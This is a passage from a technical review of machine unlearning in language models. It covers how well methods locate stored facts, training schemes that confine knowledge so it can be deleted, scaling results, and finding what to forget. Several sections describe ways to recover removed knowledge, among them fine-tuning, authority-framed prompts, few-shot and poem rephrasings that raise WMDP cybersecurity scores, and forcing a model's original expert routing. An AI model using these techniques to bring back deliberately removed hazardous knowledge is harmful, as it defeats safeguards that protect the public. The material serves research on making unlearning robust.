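A value of 1 means that every target weight outscores every other weight, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers scored each weight in several ways, including by the size of its change, by how far the change reversed what the planting had done, and by how the change compares with what the same method does to a model without the masked planting. They also combined these scores with logistic regression. They report whichever version gives the highest precision, so a low result isn't due to an unlucky choice of score.

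The experiments compared SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit with OracleGrad. AlphaEdit is an editing method that rewrites MLP matrices and is designed to leave other knowledge unchanged. OracleGrad is gradient difference that is given the true storage location and can change only the target weights. The table shows the results for email addresses on the smaller model.

| Method | Answer tokens still predicted, forget set | Answer tokens still predicted, retain set | Change in MMLU score | Precision |
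|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the model's recall of the forgotten addresses, yet it changed target and non-target weights almost equally. Each method's precision was nearly the same on the larger model as on the smaller one (0.512 for SimNPO and 0.911 for OracleGrad on the larger model). But SimNPO also severely damaged the larger model's general performance, lowering its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

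### What a precision near 0.5 means

A precision near 0.5 is less damning than it looks, because gradients carry almost no information about which individual weights hold a planted fact. Consider a matrix $W$ that receives the input $x$ for one token. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,x_j$$

The gradient for a weight depends on its row and column, but not on whether that weight helped store the fact. *LACUNA* scatters the target weights at random, so every row and column contains roughly the same share of them. A method that follows the gradient will therefore change target and non-target weights about equally, regardless of how well it makes the model forget.

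AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole components to edit. About 15% of the weights in each component are targets, so choosing good components can't raise the methods' precision. The researchers also measured precision within the chosen components and found no improvement, but a method that uses gradients within those components faces the same problem with individual weights.

The researchers also tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized the profiles about as well as with scattered masks. They kept the scattered masks because these need no assumptions about a model's architecture. Masks made of whole neurons or whole layers would be a fairer test of methods that look for those units.

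OracleGrad's high precision also follows largely from the experiment's design, since it couldn't change any non-target weight. If it had changed every target weight, the size of the change alone would have given a precision of 1. Its precision was 0.915, so at least 17% of the target weights didn't change.

### Whether precise targeting prevents recovery

The researchers also tested whether unlearning knowledge where it is stored makes it harder to recover. They fine-tuned the last two layers of each unlearned model on profiles that the model had memorized but that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times for the forgotten details and counted a profile as leaked if the right answer appeared at least once.

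The AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked a large part of the email addresses in the forget set. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The researchers take this as a sign that higher precision is associated with real erasure. But SimNPO, with a precision of only about 0.515, resisted extraction of phone numbers and driver's licence numbers just as well as OracleGrad did. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, whose precision was 0.500. A method can evidently pass this test without targeting the right weights.

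Even for email addresses, the location may not explain OracleGrad's advantage, because OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different loss functions and settings. A cleaner comparison would run gradient difference twice, once on the target weights and once on an equal number of other weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but they didn't test recovery.

OracleGrad also benefits from how the data is arranged. The profiles to be retained are stored in different weights from the ones to be forgotten, so OracleGrad can drastically change the weights it targets without affecting the retained profiles. In an ordinary model, the same weights may well store both.

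Guessing could account for some of the leaks. Email addresses are among the more predictable details, the attack had many tries, and there was no retrained model for comparison. On the larger model, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked largely the same profiles. The researchers suggest these profiles are hard to unlearn, but some of the people may instead have addresses that are easy to guess from their names. Guessing is a poor explanation for the leaked licence numbers, where the overlap between the two methods was complete, but very few profiles leaked from either method.

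The attack was also fairly mild, because it fine-tuned only layers that held none of the planted knowledge. An attacker who fine-tuned the whole model might recover more.

### How far planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

About 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens were about the profiles, or nearly 3 million per person. A private individual with a single Wikipedia article gets far less coverage in ordinary training data, and a model might store information differently when it learns it from so little text.

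When each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, neither model memorized enough of the profiles to be useful, and training without masks produced better recall than the 5% masks did. This suggests that a model trained without masks would use more of its weights. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in any compact location.

The masks control which weights the profiles changed, but ordinary text continued to update the whole model, so other weights may have adapted to those changes. The information entered through the planted weights, but the model may use many others to turn it into an answer.

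*LACUNA* is therefore only weak evidence that a better way to locate knowledge would make unlearning robust in an ordinary model. The researchers suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it from the start.

### Training a model so that knowledge can be deleted

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to do this. Backpropagation computes gradients by passing an error signal backward from the loss through every step of the model's calculation. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number $\alpha$, which depends on the training example. For a step $v$ whose output feeds into later steps $u$, the routed gradient is

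$$\frac{\tilde\partial\mathcal{L}}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial\mathcal{L}}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning along that connection. To make a model that can forget, they add extra neurons and train the model from scratch while routing chosen tokens to those neurons. They then delete the added neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

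One experiment applied this method to a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, using stories that mention trees or forests as the forget set. Another applied it to a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking the error signal at a layer's activations also disturbs learning in the layers before it, and it still lets the unwanted text change some of the layer's output weights. Their method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), lets the signal pass and masks only the final gradient of each weight. It treats the training text in three ways:

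- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the designated weights.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the program sets the designated weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text, including anything uncertain, trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the designated weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove Spanish from bilingual models with up to 64 million parameters, and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, the designated weights belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

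*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a later method that adds a small module beside each MLP for every restricted subject. GRAM is meant to let a company give different users access to different subjects from one model. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The main tests used 800-million-parameter models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The largest model had 5 billion parameters.

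These methods need a separate set of weights for every subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. In the paper's Wikipedia model, which has 1 billion parameters, each MLP has 500 "backbone" neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. For each of about 6 million articles, a random-number generator uses the title to pick 100 sinks to activate, so each sink serves about 75,000 articles on average.

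Their method doesn't block any gradients, so a fact that appears in only one article trains both the backbone and that article's sinks. Every other article also changes the backbone and interferes with what the backbone has learned, but only 1.25% of them change any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact sooner, and once the model can predict it, there is little error left to train the backbone. Facts that many articles share build up in the backbone instead. To make the model unlearn an article, the operator turns off the article's sinks, and the model uses those of the most similar article.

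### When the labels are wrong

Developers could instead filter unwanted text out before training, but the model would still learn from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing can do better because the designated weights may also learn from unlabelled text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Labelled examples create features in the designated weights that also respond to similar unlabelled text. These features reduce the prediction error on that text, so the rest of the model has less to learn from it.

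In one demonstration of gradient routing, only the token "California" was routed to a single dimension of a model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In the children's-story experiment, gradient routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the forget set was unlabelled.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text teaches the rest of the model. They first trained ordinary models on varying amounts of Spanish, then found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match the SGTM model after deletion. *Leakage* is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish:

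$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training}}$$

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but performed like an ordinary model trained on 965,000 such tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled.

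These figures may be too low because deleting weights can make some correct tokens extremely improbable, which exaggerates how much knowledge the model has lost. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage measurements. With the correction, SGTM still removed more knowledge than filtering at every rate of missed Spanish text they tried, but not when the labels caught all of it.

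Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on data with half the labels removed. They measured performance by a *compute ratio*, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. On the restricted subjects, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed considerably more knowledge. They had to shrink the modules to get good results in this setting.

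With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as a simpler approach, which trains a model without the restricted subjects and then adds a small set of fine-tuned weights for each one. When half the labels were missing, the simpler approach did no better than filtering. GRAM's advantage is therefore largely in handling imperfect labels and in its better results when several subjects are switched on at once.

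The missing labels in these tests were a random sample. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which resemble the labelled ones less and may be harder to absorb. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues is more realistic because it relied on Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which can miss biology in an article about medicine. SGTM left the model with less biology knowledge than a filter that removed only biology articles, and less than a stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

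Ghosal and colleagues didn't test their method with wrong labels. The method treats a fact that appears in several sources as shared knowledge and keeps it by design, so private details repeated in a second article would probably remain. The developer also has to define the sources before training, and how to handle a request that doesn't match one of them is an open problem. None of these methods finds the text to confine, which is a separate task.

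### What the other abilities cost

Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's effect on performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same performance with 38% less compute. The table compares SGTM with the two filters on Wikipedia. The filters have negative penalties on other subjects because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more training on the remaining ones.

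| Subject tested | Biology filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment (lower is better) | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects (lower is better) | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper also gives the last figure as 6%. Either way, performance falls modestly on unrelated subjects but sharply on neighbouring ones. A developer who wanted to remove hazardous biology from a model while keeping it good at medicine would have to weigh that 38%.

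The SGTM model also did badly on biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so much of its poor performance afterward comes from never having learned the subject well rather than from the deletion. With looser masks and more designated neurons, the penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. That version is a much better example of confining knowledge and then removing it, although it is left with somewhat more knowledge of biology than the filtered models.

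GRAM has a setting for the same trade-off, which controls how often text on a restricted subject may change the shared weights. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising this from never to always improved the compute ratio on ordinary stories from 0.90 to 0.97. But the ratio on restricted stories, where it was meant to be low, also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, performance on the retained stories got worse as the amount of routed text increased. In the virology model, deletion at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on biology text (1.69 nats). Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to restore some of its performance.

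The model by Ghosal and colleagues shows no measurable loss in general accuracy, averaging 56.0% on four general benchmarks compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. Letting all documents train the backbone probably helps, because the model can still learn from all of them.

### Attempts to bring the knowledge back

With complete labels, early gradient routing was no more robust than RMU. Cloud and colleagues retrained their small models on 64 of the forgotten stories, and the routed model recovered about as much as the RMU model after they adjusted for its general degradation. Filtering was the most robust method, and routing surpassed it only when some labels were missing.

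The researchers retrained the virology model on only two biology texts. Afterwards, its loss was still 0.18 nats higher than before deletion on biology, and 0.03 nats higher on ordinary web text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than a few words. The effect is modest, though, and they didn't run RMU or filtering at that size for comparison.

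SGTM resisted relearning much better than RMU. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on equal parts biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 50 steps. The SGTM model needed 350, the same as a model trained with the strict filter, and a model trained with the biology filter needed 325.

General weakness could explain some of this resistance, so they also compared SGTM with filtered models of similar general ability, whose training they had stopped early. SGTM recovered faster than the biology-filter model at first, then followed nearly the same path. They infer that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially and the rest more deeply.

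With GRAM, forgotten knowledge also returned about as slowly as with filtering. On the children's stories, fine-tuning raised the compute ratio on the forgotten topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The ratios are high even for filtered models because stories on different topics use much the same language. Roland and colleagues modelled an attacker with little data, and expect that one with much more could recover some of the knowledge.

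Ghosal and colleagues provide the best control. They trained one model on web text and the Harry Potter books, with all seven books sharing a set of sinks, and another on the web text alone. They then searched for short prompts that would make the models reproduce passages from the books. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the first model's compression ratios were close to the second model's. The two models also learned the books at nearly the same rate during fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps. The tests therefore found little sign of a hidden copy of the books in the backbone.

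However, switching sinks off leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them and knows how the model assigns sinks can switch the right ones back on. This may be acceptable for a company that serves the model through a chat window. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to set the sinks to zero permanently. Ghosal and colleagues describe this option but don't test it.

Deleting one Wikipedia article this way should do little harm, since any other article would lose only about 1.25 of its 100 sinks in each layer. But each deletion removes 1.25% of the remaining pool on average, so about 55 deletions would remove half of it.

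## Comparisons across model sizes

Most unlearning experiments have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The few studies that compare sizes directly disagree on whether larger models are harder to make forget. They might be harder because they memorize more of their training data.

### Facts that appear often in training

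In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. A sixth of these people had ten times as many biographies as the others, in varied wordings. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models to answer questions about the rest.

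Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn one kind of fact at a time, such as people's employers, using only questions and answers. They tested the models by asking questions and by having them complete a biography cut off just before the relevant detail.

In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent brought the score on questions below 20% for both frequent and rare people, but the score on biographies remained about 20 points higher for the frequent group. That group was harder to unlearn at every model size, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. The people are invented, so fame can't explain the difference, but varied wording may have contributed as much as repetition. Training on "I don't know" was an exception because it removed almost nothing, and the biography score stayed at 98% or higher for both groups.

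The gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. Larger models suppressed the answers to questions more effectively but completed more of the same facts correctly in biographies. The paper graphs this trend but does not give the numbers. The two larger models were also trained with a lower learning rate (0.00008 instead of 0.0002) and a slightly heavier weight on the retain set, so gentler training, and not only model size, could have left more of the biographies intact.

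The frequency effect also appeared in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. In that data, "Beijing" occurs near "China" about 28 million times and "Oranjestad" near "Aruba" about 44,000 times. Common facts were harder to unlearn than rare ones. Even when the model stopped stating a common fact, its score for recognizing the correct answer as true stayed at 99% or above. This experiment used only one model size, so it does not test the size trend.

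### Similar forgetting from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* compares four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each on TOFU, then made it unlearn 10% of the authors. They fitted each score $s$ to a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$s(N)=C\,N^{\alpha}$$

Before unlearning, the exponent was 0.269 for reproducing an answer to the original question and 0.111 for answering a paraphrased question. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore multiplies the first score by about 1.9 and the second by about 1.3. The scores can't keep growing at these rates for long, because their maximum is 1 and the score for exact reproduction was already close to that at 7 billion parameters.

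After unlearning, the exponents for both scores were between −0.04 and 0.02, and the power law fitted poorly. Models of all sizes had forgotten roughly equally well. The score for retained ability rose with parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the parameters would multiply the score by about 1.4. The pattern was the same for SimNPO and for MASC, the paper's own method.

MASC's stopping rule partly explains why forgetting is similar across model sizes. Training stops once the forgotten tokens no longer dominate their most likely alternatives at a set share of positions, so every model trains to roughly the same point. SimNPO has no such rule, so its result is more informative.

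Equal scores after unlearning also don't mean that the models kept equal amounts of knowledge. The next table compares the fitted scores after unlearning with scores on the original questions from before the models had learned anything about the authors.

| Stage | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on TOFU | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| After unlearning with MASC | 0.39 | 0.41 |
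| After unlearning with SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |

After unlearning, the small model still scored about twice as high as before it was trained on the TOFU authors, while the large model scored slightly lower than before that training. By this comparison, unlearning was more complete in the large model. However, some of the small model's higher score may only reflect TOFU's predictable phrasing, and the comparison includes no retrained models to check this.

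### Reconciling the two results

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only Krishnan and colleagues tested for the facts in biographies as well as in answers to questions. Their larger models also appeared to have forgotten the facts well when tested with questions, but revealed more in biographies. The same might be true of the Qwen models, whose TOFU scores cover only questions.

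The studies also differed in their data and training. The GPT-2 models learned their facts from scratch, over 100 passes through the training data, whereas the Qwen models learned theirs in a short fine-tuning stage after ordinary training. Knowledge acquired late and briefly may be easier to remove. The size ranges don't overlap, since the largest GPT-2 model has less than half the parameters of the smallest Qwen model. Both studies used SimNPO, so the unlearning method is a less likely explanation.

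Another result from the Qwen2.5 family is harder to reconcile. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove knowledge from the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Unlearning was harder in the larger models, while other abilities stayed stable at every size. The targets included Stephen King, whom the models had learned about in ordinary training, so the source of the knowledge may again matter.

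Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether prompts recover less unlearned knowledge from larger models. They had four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, unlearn either Harry Potter or US senators. They compared plain questions with versions that appealed to authority, for instance by addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official. They measured recovery as the gain from the authority prompt divided by the score on the plain question.

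For Harry Potter, recovery fell as size increased, with correlations of −0.92 after WHP and −0.96 after gradient ascent with a retain penalty. For senators, it rose after WHP (0.87) and hardly changed after gradient ascent (−0.12). With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and just one of these does. Even that one depends on the division:

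| Model (Harry Potter, gradient ascent) | Plain question | Authority prompt | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 4.3% | 20.7% | 16.3 | 379% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.0% | 25.3% | 16.3 | 181% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 106% |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.0% | 31.7% | 15.7 | 98% |

The prompt added about 16 points to every model's score. The relative gain fell as model size increased only because the larger models already leaked more when asked the plain question. An attacker would have recovered more facts from the two largest models than from the two smallest.

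Models that also process images show no consistent trend either. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL kept the least information about the people it was meant to forget, but its accuracy on other people fell to 64.0%. The 4-billion version had 93.7% accuracy on other people but leaked much more. Another model family, LLaVA, did not show the same pattern.

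### The cost of locating a fact

The cost of finding where knowledge is stored is easier to predict. A method that gives each weight a score, stored as a four-byte number, needs

$$\text{storage}=4\,N F\ \text{bytes}$$

for a model with $N$ parameters and $F$ separately located facts. One fact in a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB, about twice as much as the model itself in 16-bit format. A thousand facts take 28 TB. In a model with a trillion parameters, a single fact would take 4 TB.

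Computing the scores is much easier than storing them. A gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a 50-token passage needs about two trillion operations in the 7-billion-parameter model, which a modern AI chip can do in well under a second. Causal tracing produces only one number per layer per token, so its results are easy to store, but a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model needs 640 separate runs.

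A developer who handles one request at a time can discard the scores after each update, unless they are needed to compare facts or to avoid damaging one fact while removing another. Several methods reduce the storage, but each loses some precision. The figures below are calculated from the dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

| What the developer keeps | One fact | 1,000 facts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
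| A score for every weight | 28 GB | 28 TB | Nothing |
| The top 0.1% of weights, with positions | 56 MB | 56 GB | All weights below the cutoff |
| One score per MLP neuron | 1.4 MB | 1.4 GB | Differences among a neuron's 12,288 weights, and all attention weights |
| One score per layer | 128 bytes | 128 KB | Differences among roughly 200 million weights |
| One pooled score per weight for all facts | – | 28 GB | Which fact each weight serves |

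Sparse storage, in the second row, can miss weights that matter moderately for many facts. A weight that falls just below the cutoff for all 1,000 facts would not appear in the record, even though changing it might affect all of them. Pooling keeps such weights, but removing one fact later then requires locating it again. If the scores are signed, pooling can also cause positive and negative scores to cancel.

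There is little evidence so far that the lost precision would be useful. Choosing weights at random worked about as well as choosing them by score in tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues. Ordinary unlearning methods had near-chance precision on both of *LACUNA*'s models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters).

### Removing tens of thousands of facts at once

In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that all the facts to be removed lie in the same few MLP layers, so they don't store a location for each one. They build on MEMIT, a model-editing method that changes thousands of facts at once.

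For each fact, the program gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "ChatGPT is developed by", and records the vector that enters the MLP's output matrix at the last word. Let $K_w$ hold these vectors for the unwanted facts, and $K$ the corresponding vectors for the rest of the model's knowledge. The method, LAW, looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that solves

$$\max_\Delta\|\Delta K_w\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\|\Delta K\|_F^2}{\|K\|_F^2}\le\beta$$

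This disrupts the matrix's output for the unwanted facts as much as possible while limiting the disruption elsewhere to $\beta$. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Wang and colleagues estimate the limit from ordinary Wikipedia text. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, each fact adds about 66 KB per edited layer, whereas a score for every weight would take 24 GB.

The largest dataset has 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, but LAW removed only facts that the model already knew, so the test was much smaller. GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) knew 26,896 of the facts, and GPT-J knew 40,182. The table also includes two smaller datasets, zsRE and CounterFact.

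| Dataset | GPT2-XL, known facts | Still answered | GPT-J, known facts | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 1,212 | 0.5% | 1,951 | 0.0% |
| CounterFact | 3,680 | 10.9% | 5,702 | 3.1% |
| Wikipedia | 26,896 | 19.3% | 40,182 | 13.9% |

After LAW, each model still recalled more than 5,000 of the Wikipedia facts. MEMIT left more (29.7% for GPT2-XL and 25.4% for GPT-J). Ordinary training with a reversed loss removed all the facts but left the models unusable. LAW did much less damage, lowering the average score on three general tests from 51.1% to 48.3% for GPT2-XL and from 65.6% to 63.9% for GPT-J.

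A larger share of facts survived when more were removed, though the datasets also differ in content. GPT-J lost a larger share of its facts than GPT2-XL on every dataset, but two models of different designs can't establish a size trend. The survival percentages are probably too low, because a fact counted as surviving only if the answer appeared within ten tokens of one prompt. Another prompt might have recovered more.

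LAW also requires each fact to be written as a subject, a relation and an object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing knowledge from ordinary text might be harder. Larger unlearning requests also worked less well in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, where expanding the request made more information recoverable in 16 of 20 comparisons.

### Sparse features and circuits

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept, so a developer could turn off the features related to a person the model should forget. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this on TOFU with three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B.

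They suppressed the features that were more active for the forgotten author than for others, and divided the resulting increase in loss on the forget set by the increase on the retain set. A larger dictionary improved this ratio in the larger models but not in the smallest.

| Model | Ratio, 4,000 features | Ratio, 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million) | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.55 | 3.48 |
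| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help by separating the forgotten author's features from everyone else's. The evidence in Llama is mixed. From 4,000 to 16,000 features, the ratio rose even though the overlap among the most relevant features rose slightly. A high ratio also doesn't show that the model forgot much, since the two increases in loss it compares could both be small. No layer was predictably the best choice.

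The developer only has to list at most 500 features per fact, but the autoencoders themselves are large. With 64,000 features at each of Llama's 16 layers, they would have about 4.3 billion parameters, several times as many as the model. The method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the autoencoder restores the knowledge.

There is even less evidence on circuit tracing, which maps the connected components that produce an answer. Shah and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Cheng and colleagues that uses circuits to estimate how hard something will be to unlearn. This is a different task from finding the weights to change, and it doesn't show how well circuit tracing would work in larger models.

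### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small *router* sends each token to a few of them. If the knowledge were stored in one or two experts, locating it would take little compute.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that text on hazardous subjects activated several experts in three models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their method selects experts by $p^f_j$, the share of forget-set tokens that the router sends to expert $j$. Storing this share for every expert takes about 25 KB for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 120 GB for a score per weight. But the share indicates where the model processes a text, which may not be where it stores the facts.

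Routing also affects how much harm unlearning does. Under gradient difference, expert $j$ receives the gradient

$$-p^f_j\,\bar g^f_j+\lambda\,p^r_j\,\bar g^r_j$$

where $p^r_j$ is the corresponding share of retain-set tokens, and $\bar g^f_j$ and $\bar g^r_j$ are the average gradients from the tokens it receives. An expert that processes many forget-set tokens but few retain-set tokens gets little protection. Increasing $\lambda$ for the whole model doesn't fix the imbalance, so Xie and colleagues give more weight to retain-set tokens that reach the neglected experts.

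*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that standard unlearning methods can also make the router send tokens to other experts instead of removing the knowledge from the original ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the experts selected before and after unlearning fell as low as 0.21. However, the paper measured this overlap on retain-set text, so it mainly explains why the models lost other abilities.

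Forcing an unlearned model to use its original choice of experts provides more direct evidence. This raised accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from near chance (26%) to 37%. The gain is 11 percentage points, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as recovering 11% of the forgotten queries. GRIP, which restricts changes to the router so that retained text keeps its original experts, reduced the gain to 3 points.

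An attacker could get a similar result without access to the router. Putting five example questions before each WMDP question raised the ordinary unlearned model's score to 38%, and turning the question into a poem raised it to 37%. With GRIP, the scores were 28% and 29%. In *RepSelect* (2026), one epoch of relearning almost fully restored a behavioural tendency that standard methods had removed, both in a mixture-of-experts model and in two ordinary models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

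### The largest models tested

The largest dense model whose weights these studies changed is Llama-2-13B. The largest mixture of experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. *UCD* (2025) tests models up to Llama-2-70B, but it uses smaller models to steer the large model's output during generation and leaves the large model's weights unchanged. It therefore doesn't test whether knowledge can be removed from the weights of a model that size.

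These results don't support a forecast for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Going from 7 billion parameters to 700 billion would be a hundredfold increase, while the Qwen2.5 comparison covers a factor of 14 and the GPT-2 comparison a factor of about 10. Shah and colleagues also leave open whether their trends extend to frontier models. Frontier models differ from smaller ones in training data and methods as well as size, and such differences may be enough to reverse a trend even among small models.

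A localization method that fails on a small model might still work on a large one, as the results with larger feature dictionaries suggest. Testing this would be difficult even for a company with full access to a frontier model, because a proper comparison would require a retrained model of the same size.

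## Searching the training data for what must be forgotten

In practice, people who ask for a model to forget something rarely supply a forget set, the passages used to train the model to forget it. For example, a songwriter might ask a company to stop its chatbot from reproducing a song, and the company then has to find the passages itself. The lyrics are the obvious choice, but the model may also have learned them from reviews, forum posts and jokes that quote a line or two.

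In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this task forget-set curation. A curator, usually a program, takes a work and returns the passages that an unlearning method will train on. Their benchmark, CLEANSLATE, contains 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books. They tested it on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The search gets harder as training sets grow to trillions of tokens. A program with an index can still look for exact words, as Jha and colleagues did in a web snapshot of about 9 trillion tokens. But an exact search misses paraphrases, translations and lines with a single changed word. A larger corpus contains more of these, and more text that matches by coincidence. Building forget sets from much smaller collections already used all 3 terabytes of memory on their machine.

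### When a passage counts as reproduced

CLEANSLATE divides each work into overlapping windows. A window consists of a prefix $x$ of 100 characters and a suffix $z$ of the next 100, and a new window starts every 10 characters. The probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

Jha and colleagues call the window *extractable* if $p_z\ge0.001$. At that threshold, sampling 1,000 continuations would produce the exact suffix at least once about 63% of the time. For a 25-token suffix, the model has to give each token a probability of about 0.76 on average to reach the threshold.

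A request lists 50 works for which at least 5% of the windows are extractable, though only 38 works qualified for OLMo-3-7B. Unlearning should make the listed works' windows unextractable without affecting the extractable windows of any other work. The model should still answer questions about the listed works, such as where Harry Potter sleeps at the Dursleys' house.

An extractable window doesn't prove that the model saw the work in training. Llama-3.1-8B is older than The Weeknd's song "Drive", but it assigns high probability to parts of the chorus because the prefix and suffix are nearly the same. The test also misses near-verbatim copying, such as a verse reproduced with one word changed in every window.

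### The corpus footprint of a song

The *corpus footprint* of a work is all the text in the training data that may help a model reproduce it. Jha and colleagues measure the literal part of the footprint by coverage. For a work with $m$ words, it is the share of words that belong to a run of at least $N$ words also found in the corpus:

$$\text{cov}_{\ge N}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{word } j \text{ lies in a matching run of at least } N \text{ words}\big]$$

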